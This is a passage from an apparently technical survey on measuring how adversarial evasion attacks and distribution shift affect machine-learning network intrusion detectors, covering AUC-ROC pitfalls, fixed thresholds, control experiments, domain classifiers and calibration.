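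The area consists of five columns, one for each benign flow. Each column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the share of malicious flows that score higher than that benign flow. The height is 2/4 for the benign flow at 0.7, 3/4 for the one at 0.4, and 1 for the other three:

AUC-ROC = (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.85

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a malicious flow with a benign one, and the malicious flow has the higher score in 17 of them, or 85%. With M malicious and N benign flows, the general formula is

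AUC-ROC = (pairs with the malicious flow higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (M × N)

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (1982), Hanley and McNeil explained this interpretation for medical diagnosis and noted that the already well-known Wilcoxon statistic estimates the same probability. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues show that AUC-ROC also equals 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each malicious flow's score in turn. In the example, those FPRs are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.15, so AUC-ROC is again 0.85.

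AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, and its formula contains no threshold. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves it unchanged. Halving every score in the example would keep AUC-ROC at 0.85, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then raise no alarms.

AUC-ROC doesn't depend on prevalence, because it is computed over pairs of one malicious and one benign flow. If the test set had ten copies of each benign flow, the number of correctly ranked pairs and the total number of pairs would both be ten times as large, so AUC-ROC wouldn't change. F1 would. But AUC-ROC stays the same only if the extra benign flows resemble the existing ones. Adding benign flows that are very easy to recognise raises AUC-ROC without any improvement in the detector.

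### The part of the curve that a detector can use

A network operator has to run the detector at one threshold, usually a strict one. On a network with a million benign flows a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means 1,000. If the operator can't accept an FPR above 0.1%, 99.9% of the width of the ROC curve is irrelevant. Losing all recall in the usable part of the curve lowers AUC-ROC by at most 0.001.

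Models with similar AUC-ROCs can differ much more in recall at a fixed FPR, as two comparisons by Arp and colleagues on unaltered data show. Kitsune and the simple packet-count rule had AUC-ROCs 3 points apart (0.968 and 0.998), but their recalls at an FPR of 0.1% differed by 11 points. Three models for finding flaws in source code had AUC-ROCs of 0.982, 0.984 and 0.986. At an FPR of 2.9%, their recalls were 0.894, 0.818 and 0.963, so the model with the lowest AUC-ROC caught more flaws than the one ranked above it.

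An attack can do its damage in the same narrow part of the curve. Suppose 90% of malicious flows score above every benign flow, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as benign flows. A flow in the larger group outranks every benign flow, while one in the smaller group outranks half of them on average:

AUC-ROC before = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

An attack then moves the larger group to just below the top 1% of benign scores. Each of those flows still outranks 99% of benign flows:

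AUC-ROC after = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.0001. The only malicious flows still detected are the top 0.1% of the smaller group. Lowering the threshold until the FPR just exceeds 1% would restore recall to 0.90 but produce ten times as many false alarms.

Small drops in AUC-ROC are therefore weak evidence of robustness. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment in which Martins and colleagues attacked six detectors. One used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input. It appeared the most robust because its AUC fell by only 1% on each of two datasets, but the AUC in the invented example also fell by about 1%. The autoencoder may well have kept most of its recall at a low FPR, but its AUC alone can't establish that.

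### A perfect ranking with no alarms

Recall and F1 can also fall while AUC-ROC stays the same, if the threshold is too high. Suppose all benign flows score below 0.2, all malicious flows score 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. An attack lowers every malicious score to 0.3. Each malicious flow still scores higher than every benign one, so AUC-ROC stays at 1. But no flow reaches the threshold, so recall and F1 fall from 1 to 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore both to 1 without causing false alarms.

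The defender could have avoided this failure without knowing anything about the attack. A threshold based on benign scores would have been close to 0.2, and the altered flows would still have set off alarms.

Severo and colleagues found a milder mismatch on unaltered traffic. A random forest trained on all the labelled data had an AUC-ROC of 0.964 but an F1 of only 0.765 at the common threshold of 0.5, where it missed 37% of attacks. A forest trained on eight flows per category ranked the flows less well (AUC-ROC 0.922) but had a higher F1 (0.865). They attribute part of this difference to the threshold. F1 alone would therefore be a misleading baseline for an attack study comparing the two forests.

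Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Diff-DDoS*. For each ten-minute period, their detector takes mobile phone activity across a grid of 81 map cells in Milan and scores every cell for signs of an attack. They generated attacks that closely resembled normal activity and retrained a 50-layer neural network on similar attacks. For floods of text messages, the retrained network had an AUC of 1.0 but an F1 of only 4.82% at a threshold of 0.5. There were no false alarms, so recall was about 2.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raised F1 to 99.55%, still without false alarms.

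Hussain and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the attack and that only the threshold was wrong. Their test is too easy to support this conclusion. They chose the threshold on half of the attacked test grids and measured F1 on the other half. Neither half included normal grids, so the only benign cells were the 41 unattacked ones in each grid. The 40 attacked cells also appear to be the same in every grid, so a detector that had only memorised their positions would have an AUC of 1.0.

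Another of their results suggests that this concern is realistic. A network trained on PGD attacks had an F1 of 66.8% for text-message floods when tested on the full set of 168 attacked and 167 normal grids. A detector that flagged the same 40 cells in every grid, attacked or not, would get exactly the same score. The network reached 100% when it was tested with a new threshold on attacked grids alone. A reset threshold therefore has to be tested on normal traffic before anyone concludes that it solves the problem.

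### When AUC-ROC falls below 0.5

An AUC-ROC of 0.5 means that a malicious flow is as likely to score below a benign flow as above it. Below 0.5, the benign flow usually scores higher. Alatwi and Morisset's 2021 review reports a "ROC metric", presumably AUC-ROC, of 0.37 for a neural network that Peng and colleagues attacked on NSL-KDD. An AUC-ROC of 0.37 means that the benign flow scored higher in 63% of pairs, if there were no ties.

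Such a value can be correct. An attack algorithm may keep lowering a malicious flow's score past the threshold and below typical benign scores. If benign flows score between 0.01 and 0.3 and the altered flows end up at 0.001, AUC-ROC is 0. Running the attack on benign flows too also lowers AUC-ROC, because it raises their scores.

Reversing the order of the scores turns an AUC of 0.37 into 0.63, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* explains for classifiers in general. But the reversed detector would miss unaltered attacks, which still have high scores. The low AUC does mean that the altered flows can still be distinguished from benign traffic. A defender could add an alarm for suspiciously low scores, although an attacker who knew about it could aim for scores in the middle of the benign range.

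An AUC-ROC below 0.5 on a clean baseline is usually caused by a mistake, such as using the model's probability for the benign class as the score. The evaluator should rule this out before running any attack.

An AUC-ROC of 0.5 doesn't always mean that the detector is guessing. If half of the malicious flows score above all benign flows and half score below them, AUC-ROC is 0.5, but the detector can catch half of the attacks without any false alarms. According to Alatwi and Morisset, an experiment by Wang lowered a neural network's AUC from 0.94 to 0.44 with FGSM, 0.5 with JSMA and 0.80 with C&W. These values alone don't determine how many altered flows would still have set off an alarm.

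Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, used PGD against a random forest and a neural network on UNSW-NB15. With changes of up to 1% of each feature's range, AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.77 for the forest and from 0.77 to 0.56 for the neural network. With changes of up to 10% or 15%, AUC was 0.50 for both models, which Heydari and Nyarko describe as near-random performance. The same value could come from a model that gives almost every flow the same score, or from a mixture of very high and very low scores. Recall at a fixed FPR would help tell these cases apart.

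### AUC computed from yes-or-no outputs

AUC-ROC needs the detector's scores. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, note that a fixed division into positive and negative predictions is not enough. Software will still calculate an area from such predictions, however. The curve then has a single point between its two corners, and the area under the straight lines joining them is

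AUC from yes-or-no outputs = (1 + recall − FPR) / 2

AUC-ROC computed from predicted labels instead of scores is balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold and can be far from the true AUC-ROC. Suppose an attack lowers all malicious scores from 0.9 to 0.3, which is below the threshold but still above every benign score. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, while the true AUC-ROC stays at 1. If an attack instead moves 90% of malicious flows below the top 1% of benign scores, balanced accuracy at an FPR of 0.1% falls from 0.95 to 0.50, while the true AUC-ROC only falls to 0.941.

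Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023), in *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, may have made the mistake of computing AUC from yes-or-no labels. Their pseudocode passes the same predictions to the function that draws the ROC curve and to the one that computes precision and recall, which requires such labels. Their AUC also stays close to accuracy. On clean CIC-IDS2017 data, AUC was 98.55% and accuracy 98.54%. Under FGSM they were 59.2% and 57.95%, and under the other three attacks AUC was again less than two points above accuracy. If the AUC did come from yes-or-no labels, its 39-point fall under FGSM mostly repeats the fall in accuracy and is no evidence that the model's ranking collapsed.

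### What to report beside AUC-ROC

Recall at a fixed FPR is the most direct alternative. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss it as a single index for medical tests and give a way to calculate its confidence limits. It measures what the operator needs to know, the share of attacks detected at a given false-alarm rate, but it describes only one point on the curve. At very low FPRs, that point depends on a handful of high-scoring benign flows. Studies that choose different FPRs are also hard to compare.

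Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen maximum. Dividing this area by the maximum FPR gives the average recall over that range. Arp and colleagues recommend bounding the AUC this way, with the maximum set at an FPR that produces no more false alarms than analysts could handle. If the maximum is too high, the partial AUC includes parts of the curve that the operator can't use.

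A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike the ROC curve, it depends on the share of positives in the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that a random classifier's precision equals this share, which is 0.5 in a balanced test set but 0.09 with one positive for every ten negatives. In the data that Severo and colleagues used, 56% of flows were attacks, so random scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.56.

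The table applies these measures to the attack that moves 90% of malicious flows below the top 1% of benign scores.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 0.90 | Almost 0 |
| Average recall up to 1% FPR | 0.90 | Almost 0 |
| Average recall up to 5% FPR | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Precision-recall area, 50% malicious | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Precision-recall area, 10% malicious | 0.92 | 0.71 |
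| Precision-recall area, 1% malicious | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The area under the precision-recall curve clearly shows the damage from an attack when malicious flows are rare, but on a balanced test set it shows little of it, as is also true of AUC-ROC. A study that reports this area should therefore give the proportion of malicious flows in its test set and, if possible, recalculate the curve for a realistic proportion.

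Davis and Goadrich (2006) argued in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves on highly skewed data. They also proved that one detector's curve lies above another's throughout the ROC plot if and only if it does so in the precision-recall plot. Switching plots therefore can't change which of those detectors is better, but it can change how large the difference looks. When the curves cross, AUC-ROC and the area under the precision-recall curve may rank the detectors differently. Davis and Goadrich also warn that joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives incorrect values.

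Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, associate precision-recall analysis with tasks where correctly recognised negatives add no value. This fits intrusion detection fairly well, since an analyst gains little when a model correctly classifies another million obviously harmless flows. Adding such flows to the test set lowers the FPR and raises AUC-ROC, but leaves precision unchanged as long as none of them raises an alarm.

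McDermott and colleagues dispute the common claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for imbalanced data. They found 424 papers that make it, 167 of them without a citation. Many of the others cite Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curve for skewed data but not the area under it. McDermott and colleagues argue that the real difference between the two areas is how they weight ranking errors. Swapping two neighbouring flows that are in the wrong order raises AUC-ROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more when their scores are high. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives do much more harm than false negatives, and AUC-ROC when missed cases are the main concern or the relative harm is unknown.

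Intrusion detection doesn't fit either category exactly. A missed attack can do serious damage, but analysts can only check a limited number of alarms. That limit is a good reason to focus on the highest scores, regardless of how rare attacks are. Recall at the FPR that analysts can handle reflects this limit directly, so it should usually be the main result.

The usefulness of AUC-ROC is also disputed outside security. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that ROC analysis does not coherently inform treatment decisions, because a doctor needs the probability of illness given the prediction, whereas the curve shows rates among people already known to be ill or healthy. Similarly, an analyst looking at an alarm needs precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker,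 Bosch and colleagues, 2024) defends AUC-ROC as one metric among several and argues that some of the criticism would apply to any metric. AUC-ROC is still worth reporting for an evasion attack, because comparing it with recall helps distinguish a damaged ranking from a badly placed threshold.

### Setting the threshold and keeping it

The evaluator should choose the threshold before running any attack. If a network carries a million benign flows a day and analysts can check 1,000 false alarms a day, the FPR can be at most 0.1%. The evaluator scores the benign flows in a clean validation set and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of them exceed it, then measures the baseline recall and checks the FPR on the clean test set. The same threshold applies to every attack and perturbation budget.

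Setting the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR) requires a large validation set. With 1,000 benign flows, a single flow determines the threshold. With 100,000, about 100 flows lie above it, and the resulting FPR is uncertain by about a fifth even if the flows are independent. Near-copies from the same session would increase that uncertainty.

A defender doesn't normally have labelled examples of the altered traffic before an attack, so choosing the threshold on attacked test data uses information the defender would lack in practice. Arp and colleagues warn that even a threshold chosen on clean test data may be hard to reproduce on a real network, because traffic varies so much.

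Some studies tune the threshold on test data anyway. *Not All Relations Are Equal* (2026), which presents a detector based on records of activity inside computers, selects the threshold with the highest test F1 for each dataset. If an evasion study did this separately before and after an attack, it would compare the best possible F1 before the attack with the best possible F1 after it. For the attack in the table, at a prevalence of 1%, the tuned F1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.62, while F1 with the threshold fixed at an FPR of 0.1% would fall from 0.90 to almost zero. For the attack that lowers all malicious scores from 0.9 to 0.3, the tuned F1 would not fall at all.

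Resetting the threshold after an attack hides damage when it uses the altered malicious flows to find a more favourable threshold, often at a higher FPR. Resetting to the same FPR on benign traffic does not change the threshold if the attack alters only malicious flows, because the benign scores stay the same.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows the limits of recalibration. Its detector returns a set of possible labels for each sample, using a cutoff meant to make the set contain the correct label 95% of the time. A cutoff chosen on clean traffic missed this target under attack on all three datasets. Recalculating the cutoff on traffic altered in the same way brought the rate back to about 95%. On one dataset, the sets still contained little more than one label on average. On the other two, the detector reached the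 target mainly by returning several labels, because the correct one often ranked third or lower out of five.

Resetting the threshold can still help with diagnosis, provided the study reports the result separately from the main one. The evaluator should report recall at the original threshold first, then recall at the new threshold and the FPR it produces on benign traffic. If recall recovers at the same FPR, the original threshold was too high. If it recovers only at a much higher FPR, the attack has damaged the ranking at the low FPRs where the detector has to operate.

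## Separating the effect of the attack from distribution shift

A detector can lose recall even when nobody is trying to evade it, because traffic changes over time and differs between networks. Replaying recorded packets in a laboratory can also change their features. An evasion attack changes the traffic too, but the attacker chooses the change to lower the detector's scores. To measure how much of a drop comes from that choice, the evaluator has to compare the attack's effect with the effect of changes that were not chosen to lower the scores.

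### Kinds of shift

The probability of meeting a flow with features x and label y factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The usual categories of shift differ in which factor changes:

- Covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of feature values, but not p(y | x). If employees start making video calls, the network carries more long flows with many bytes, but a flow with given features is as likely to be malicious as before.
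- Label shift changes p(y), the share of malicious traffic, but not p(x | y). Recall and the FPR stay the same, while precision and F1 change.
- Concept drift changes p(y | x). A small connection to the same outside server every ten minutes may be a good sign of infection until the company installs software that checks for updates this way.

The survey *On the Robustness of ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) lists these three, but papers use the terms differently. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in p(x, y) as concept drift, including covariate shift. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) calls a change in p(y | x) real drift and a change in p(x) virtual drift.

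Adversarial drift is a change in the data that an attacker causes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe it as a change that affects only the malicious samples, depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and is meant to make that classifier fail. An evasion attack on a test set fits this description, changing p(x | malicious) but not the benign flows.

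Whether the attack also changes p(y | x) depends on where the altered flows end up. Suppose 1,000 benign and 10 malicious flows have similar features, so about 1% of the flows in that region are malicious. If an attack moves 90 more malicious flows there, the share rises to about 9%, and a detector that treats the region as harmless is wrong more often. If the altered flows end up where there is no benign traffic, a detector could learn to recognise them from examples. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss an extreme case called data nullification, in which attacks imitate benign samples so closely that no classifier using the same features can separate the two. Retraining can't help in that case, so the defender needs new features.

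### Four measurements on the same flows

An evaluator can separate the effect of the attack on recall from that of distribution shift by scoring the same malicious flows under four conditions, with the same detector and threshold throughout. The first is the clean baseline. In the second, the no-attack control, the evaluator replays the packets unchanged, records them again and recalculates the features. In the third, the evaluator randomly changes each flow by the same amount as the attack does, within the same validity rules, and then replays it. The fourth uses the optimised attack.

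The recalls in this example are invented:

| Condition | Recall | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | | |
| Replay without an attack | 0.90 | 0.06 | Replaying, recording and feature calculation |
| Random change | 0.82 | 0.08 | Sensitivity to valid changes of this size |
| Optimised attack | 0.35 | 0.47 | The attacker's choice of change |

Recall falls by 61 points between the first and last measurements, but 14 of those points, or 23% of the drop, appear without any optimisation against the detector. A study with only those two measurements would attribute the whole drop to the attack.

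### The no-attack control

Replaying traffic can change the gaps between packets, and the recording may miss some packets. A different timeout setting can cut one flow into two. The no-attack control measures the combined effect of these changes, so identifying the cause takes further tests, such as recalculating the features from the original recording without replaying it.

The control also does not show whether the same loss would occur on a real network. The loss of six points is an artefact of the laboratory if it arises because the replay tool distorts packet timing, but it will persist after deployment if it comes from a difference between the program that produced the training data and the one the operator uses.

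The evaluator should also replay the benign flows. If replaying raises every score slightly, recall on the malicious flows will rise, and the procedure will look harmless unless the evaluator checks the false positive rate.

Experiments in feature space can use an easier version of this control. The evaluator runs the complete attack code, including any steps that clip, round or repair the features, with a perturbation budget of zero. If recall differs from its value on clean data, something in the code other than the adversarial perturbation is changing the flows.

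An experiment in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation* shows why it is worth separating the effect of an attack from distribution shift. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on 20,000 flows altered by FGSM and PGD. For both attacks, accuracy fell from 0.9987 to 0.8049 at ε = 0.01 and was still exactly 0.8049 at 0.03 and 0.05. They take this plateau as a sign of robustness.

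However, about 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are benign, so a forest that classified everything as benign would also have an accuracy of about 0.80. The attack may already have hidden nearly every malicious flow at the smallest budget, so larger budgets could have little further effect. Or the clipping and repair steps may have lowered accuracy regardless of the budget. Recall on the malicious flows would test the first explanation, and a run with ε = 0 would test the second.

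### The random change

Changing flows at random shows whether the detector is fragile in general or only in the directions that the attack exploits. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* describes a random-sign control, which has the same budget as the optimised attacks but raises or lowers each feature at random. The randomly altered flows and the attacked flows then go through the same repair step, which clips values to the training range, rounds whole-number features and puts each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order.

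This control differs from FGSM mainly in how it chooses the signs. In the earlier logistic regression example, with 80 features, weights of size 0.5 and ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers the weighted sum by 2, but random signs mostly cancel out. Their average effect is zero, with a standard deviation of

ε × m × √n = 0.05 × 0.5 × √80 ≈ 0.22

FGSM lowers the predicted probability that the traffic is malicious from 0.82 to 0.38, while a typical random change of the same size leaves it between 0.78 and 0.85. A large gap between the effects of random and optimised changes is therefore normal for a linear model with many features.

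Random changes can still greatly reduce a detector's performance when they are large or when the detector relies on a few features. In the CTU-13 experiment, random additions to three features hid most of the botnet traffic. Alhajjar and colleagues used randomly generated perturbations as the baseline for their three optimised attacks. If an optimised attack does no better than this baseline, the optimisation has added nothing.

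The random change used as a control must be the same size as the adversarial change after any repairs, because the repair step may undo more of one than of the other. For an attack that changes only a few features, such as JSMA, the control should change the same number of features. The evaluator should repeat the random change several times and average the recalls. Keeping the most successful of 1,000 random changes for each flow would turn the control into a query attack, because the selection uses the detector's outputs.

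### The optimised attack

The remaining 47 points come from choosing the change instead of drawing it at random. The attack may have exploited a flaw peculiar to the detector, or it may just have made the flows more like benign traffic, which would make them harder for any detector to catch.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes a change that could help separate these explanations. It moves each malicious flow part of the way towards μ, the average benign flow:

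x′ = x + ε(μ − x)

The direction comes from the traffic alone, without information about the detector. Suppose a change of this kind, equal in size to the optimised one, lowers recall to 0.50. Of the 47 points lost, 32 would then come from moving towards benign traffic, and 15 from the attack's use of information about the detector or its substitute. At ε = 1, every altered feature has its average benign value and the flow may no longer be an attack, so missing it is hardly a weakness of the detector.

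Another test follows from Sethi and Kantardzic's point that adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier. The evaluator generates one set of attack flows against the detector and another, with the same budget, against an unrelated model, then runs the detector on both. Much lower recall on the first set means the attack depends on details of this detector, while similar recall on both sets means the models share the weakness.

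### Why the split depends on the order

The no-attack control comes first in the table, but the evaluator could also apply the attack to the original records and replay the flows afterwards. Suppose the attack alone lowers recall from 0.96 to 0.50, and replaying the altered flows then lowers it to 0.35:

| Order | Loss from replay | Loss from attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay first | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
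| Attack first | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The loss from the attack in the first row is 0.55 because it includes the 0.08 that a random change would also have caused.

The order in which replaying and the attack are applied matters because detection depends on a threshold. Suppose a flow scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50. Replaying lowers the score by 0.10 and the attack lowers it by 0.35. Either change alone leaves the flow detected, at 0.80 or 0.55, but together they lower the score to 0.45 and the detector misses it. The miss is then attributed to whichever change was applied second, although both were necessary.

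Averaging the results from the two orders attributes 0.105 of the drop in recall to replay and 0.505 to the attack. This treats the two causes equally, but neither figure comes from an actual comparison. Replaying first is usually more useful, because a deployed detector only receives traffic that has passed through its own recording system. The evaluator can then report how much recall the attack removes under those conditions, and give the result for the other order as a check.

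### Attacking older and newer traffic

The four measurements all start from the same recording. To learn how the attack interacts with natural changes in traffic, the evaluator also has to run the attack on later traffic or on traffic from another network. This gives four recall values, one with the attack and one without it for both the familiar and the new traffic.

The combined effect of the attack and the shift could be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. New malicious traffic may already score closer to the threshold, which would make the attack easier. But the detector may also miss so much of this traffic that the attack has little left to hide. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) poses this as an open problem for intrusion detection and considers a "blind" attacker, who doesn't know that drift has already weakened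 the detector. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on Android malware, where most studies of evasion assume that the data stay the same over time. Studies that test both attack and shift may still test them separately. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, for instance, runs its evasion attack only on the dataset used for training.

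*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports all four recalls for three models on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The familiar traffic comes from a random split. For the later traffic, the models were trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested on the rest. The attacked recall is the lowest that any attack achieved with a budget of up to 0.2, enough to roughly double a typical feature's value.

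| Model | Random split, clean | Random split, attacked | Later traffic, clean | Later traffic, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.803 |

The attack lowered the convolutional network's score by 9.0 points on the random split and by 15.9 points on later traffic. The passage of time alone lowered it by 3.7 points. Together, time and the attack lowered it by 19.6 points, more than the 12.7-point sum of their separate effects. The tree-based models show the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

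The true effect on later traffic may be larger still, because the threshold was set for an FPR of 1% but gave 1.4% to 1.6% on later benign traffic. Raising the threshold to restore 1% would lower recall further. On the other hand, the models for the two splits were trained on different data, so the comparison does not test one fixed detector on both kinds of traffic. The shift is also mild, because the later flows come from the same few days and the same testbed.

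Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi tested a much larger distribution shift by applying models trained on CIC-IDS2017 to one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where 72.6% of flows were benign. The table shows accuracy on clean flows and under PGD with ε = 0.03.

| Model | 2017, clean | 2017, attacked | 2018, clean | 2018, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.999 | 0.805 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.754 | 0.080 | 0.328 |
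| Multilayer perceptron | 0.982 | 0.350 | 0.674 | 0.638 |
| Convolutional network | 0.941 | 0.805 | 0.036 | 0.347 |

They conclude that adversarial changes computed on the 2017 data don't automatically transfer to the 2018 data. The random forest's results are weak evidence for this. Its accuracy on the unmodified 2018 data is close to the proportion of benign flows in that data, so it probably missed almost every malicious flow even before the attack.

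Logistic regression and the convolutional network both had an accuracy below 0.1 on clean data, although calling every flow malicious would have given 0.274. They were systematically wrong, possibly because of an error in matching the labels of the two datasets. The attack then appeared to improve them, an effect Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi compare to benign data augmentation.

The improvement may come from the processing around the attack, because the attack code moves values outside the training range back into it. If the 2018 flows had many such values, this step alone could considerably change the output of logistic regression. It would not affect the random forest, because a value beyond the training range falls on the same side of every split as the nearest value inside it. Applying the same processing to the 2018 data without the attack would test this explanation.

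A useful four-way comparison therefore needs recall and the FPR for all four cases, the same attack types in the old and new traffic, and one fixed detector. The evaluator should also state whether the attacker recomputed the attack for the new traffic or reused the changes designed for the old traffic.

### Domain classifiers

Recall shows whether a shift affected the detector, but the features can change without affecting recall. A domain classifier measures the change in the features. The evaluator labels one set of flows "old" and the other "new", trains a model to tell them apart, and calculates its AUC-ROC on flows left out of training. An AUC-ROC near 0.5 means the model found no difference, and a value near 1 means it could almost always tell which set a flow came from.

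Three comparisons are useful in an evasion study:

- Clean malicious flows against the same flows after replaying show whether the procedure left traces.
- Original malicious flows against altered ones show whether the attack is recognisable.
- Altered malicious flows against benign ones show whether a detector could still separate the two classes. A value near 0.5 suggests data nullification, unless the domain classifier is simply too weak.

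All versions of a flow, and preferably all flows from its campaign, must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Old and new traffic also have to be compared separately for benign and malicious flows. If 20% of the old flows and 50% of the new ones are malicious, and nothing else has changed, a model that recognises malicious flows perfectly could distinguish new traffic from old with an AUC-ROC of 0.65 by labelling malicious flows as new.

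One feature that the detector ignores, such as a timestamp, can be enough to separate two sets of flows perfectly, so a high AUC-ROC doesn't mean that the shift is harmful. It also doesn't mean that the altered flows are impossible.

Alatawi's attack-type classifier illustrates this second limit. It predicts which of eight algorithms altered a flow. F1 was 1.00 for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO, and between 0.93 and 0.95 for JSMA, HopSkipJump and the two versions of C&W, so the algorithms left recognisable traces. FGSM's fixed step, for instance, might be easy for a tree-based model to detect.

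But the classifier only compared altered flows with each other, so its success doesn't show that real traffic never contains such traces. An attacker's tool that pads every packet to exactly 1,200 bytes would produce real traffic that is also easy to recognise. An impossible flow, meanwhile, might contain nothing that identifies the algorithm behind it. Alatawi altered the flows in feature space and compared detectors only on clean and attacked data, so the experiment doesn't separate traces of optimisation from those that random changes would leave. Alatawi also cautions that the classifier can attribute flows only to the eight algorithms it was trained on. It may therefore be of little use against a new attack.

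### Calibration under shift

A shift can also make a detector's probabilities misleading. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the flows to which it gives a malicious probability of 0.8 really are malicious. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It divides the predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

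ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. If a model classifies 1,000 flows with 95% confidence but gets only 750 right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

Alalawi (2026, *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*) tested three models on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 without adversarial changes. The official test set of NSL-KDD contains attack types missing from its training set, while UNSW-NB15 has the same attack categories in both. Alalawi compared the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out training data with the ECE on the official test data, and used a domain classifier to measure the shift between the two sets of data.

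| Dataset | ECE without shift | ECE with shift | AUC-ROC of domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, new attack types | 0.000–0.007 | 0.170–0.209 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15, same categories | 0.011–0.030 | 0.025–0.068 | 0.81 |

The domain classifier detected a clear shift in both datasets, but calibration became much worse only on NSL-KDD, where many unfamiliar attacks were confidently labeled benign. XGBoost detected just 8% of that dataset's remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider tries to gain access to a machine. The size of a shift measured by a domain classifier is therefore a poor guide to how much the shift harms a model.

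New attack types do not always reduce recall much. Alalawi removed one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data, and recall stayed at 0.98 or higher for six of the seven families. It fell from 0.90 to 0.40 for Fuzzers, which send malformed or random input. Fuzzers were also the hardest family to distinguish from benign traffic. Alalawi suggests that resemblance to benign traffic matters more than novelty, but describes this as an association, not a proven cause.

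UNSW-NB15 may make unseen attacks look too easy to detect, because a model can use the shortcut that Flood found in the dataset's protocol and time-to-live features to recognise an unfamiliar attack without having learned anything about it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports far worse results from a similar test on corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%. Average recall on unseen families was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, 25.8% for a convolutional network and 22.8% for a transformer. The same four models kept a recall of at least 90.9% under the strongest adversarial changes to familiar attacks, with budgets up to 0.2, so a detector that resists small changes to known attacks may still miss new ones.

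### Drift alarms that attackers can evade

Operators can run a separate drift detector that warns them when traffic no longer resembles the training data. Designers of these detectors usually assume that the change is natural. An attacker who knows about the drift detector can try to evade both it and the intrusion detector.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3, a method that signals drift when the number of samples in the region where a classifier is uncertain suddenly rises. Their simulated attacker probes the classifier, trains several models on its outputs and discards attack samples on which those models disagree. The remaining samples lie well inside the benign region, so the number in the uncertain region doesn't rise. MD3 didn't signal drift on any of the four datasets. None of these contained network traffic, but the method of evasion doesn't depend on the type of data.

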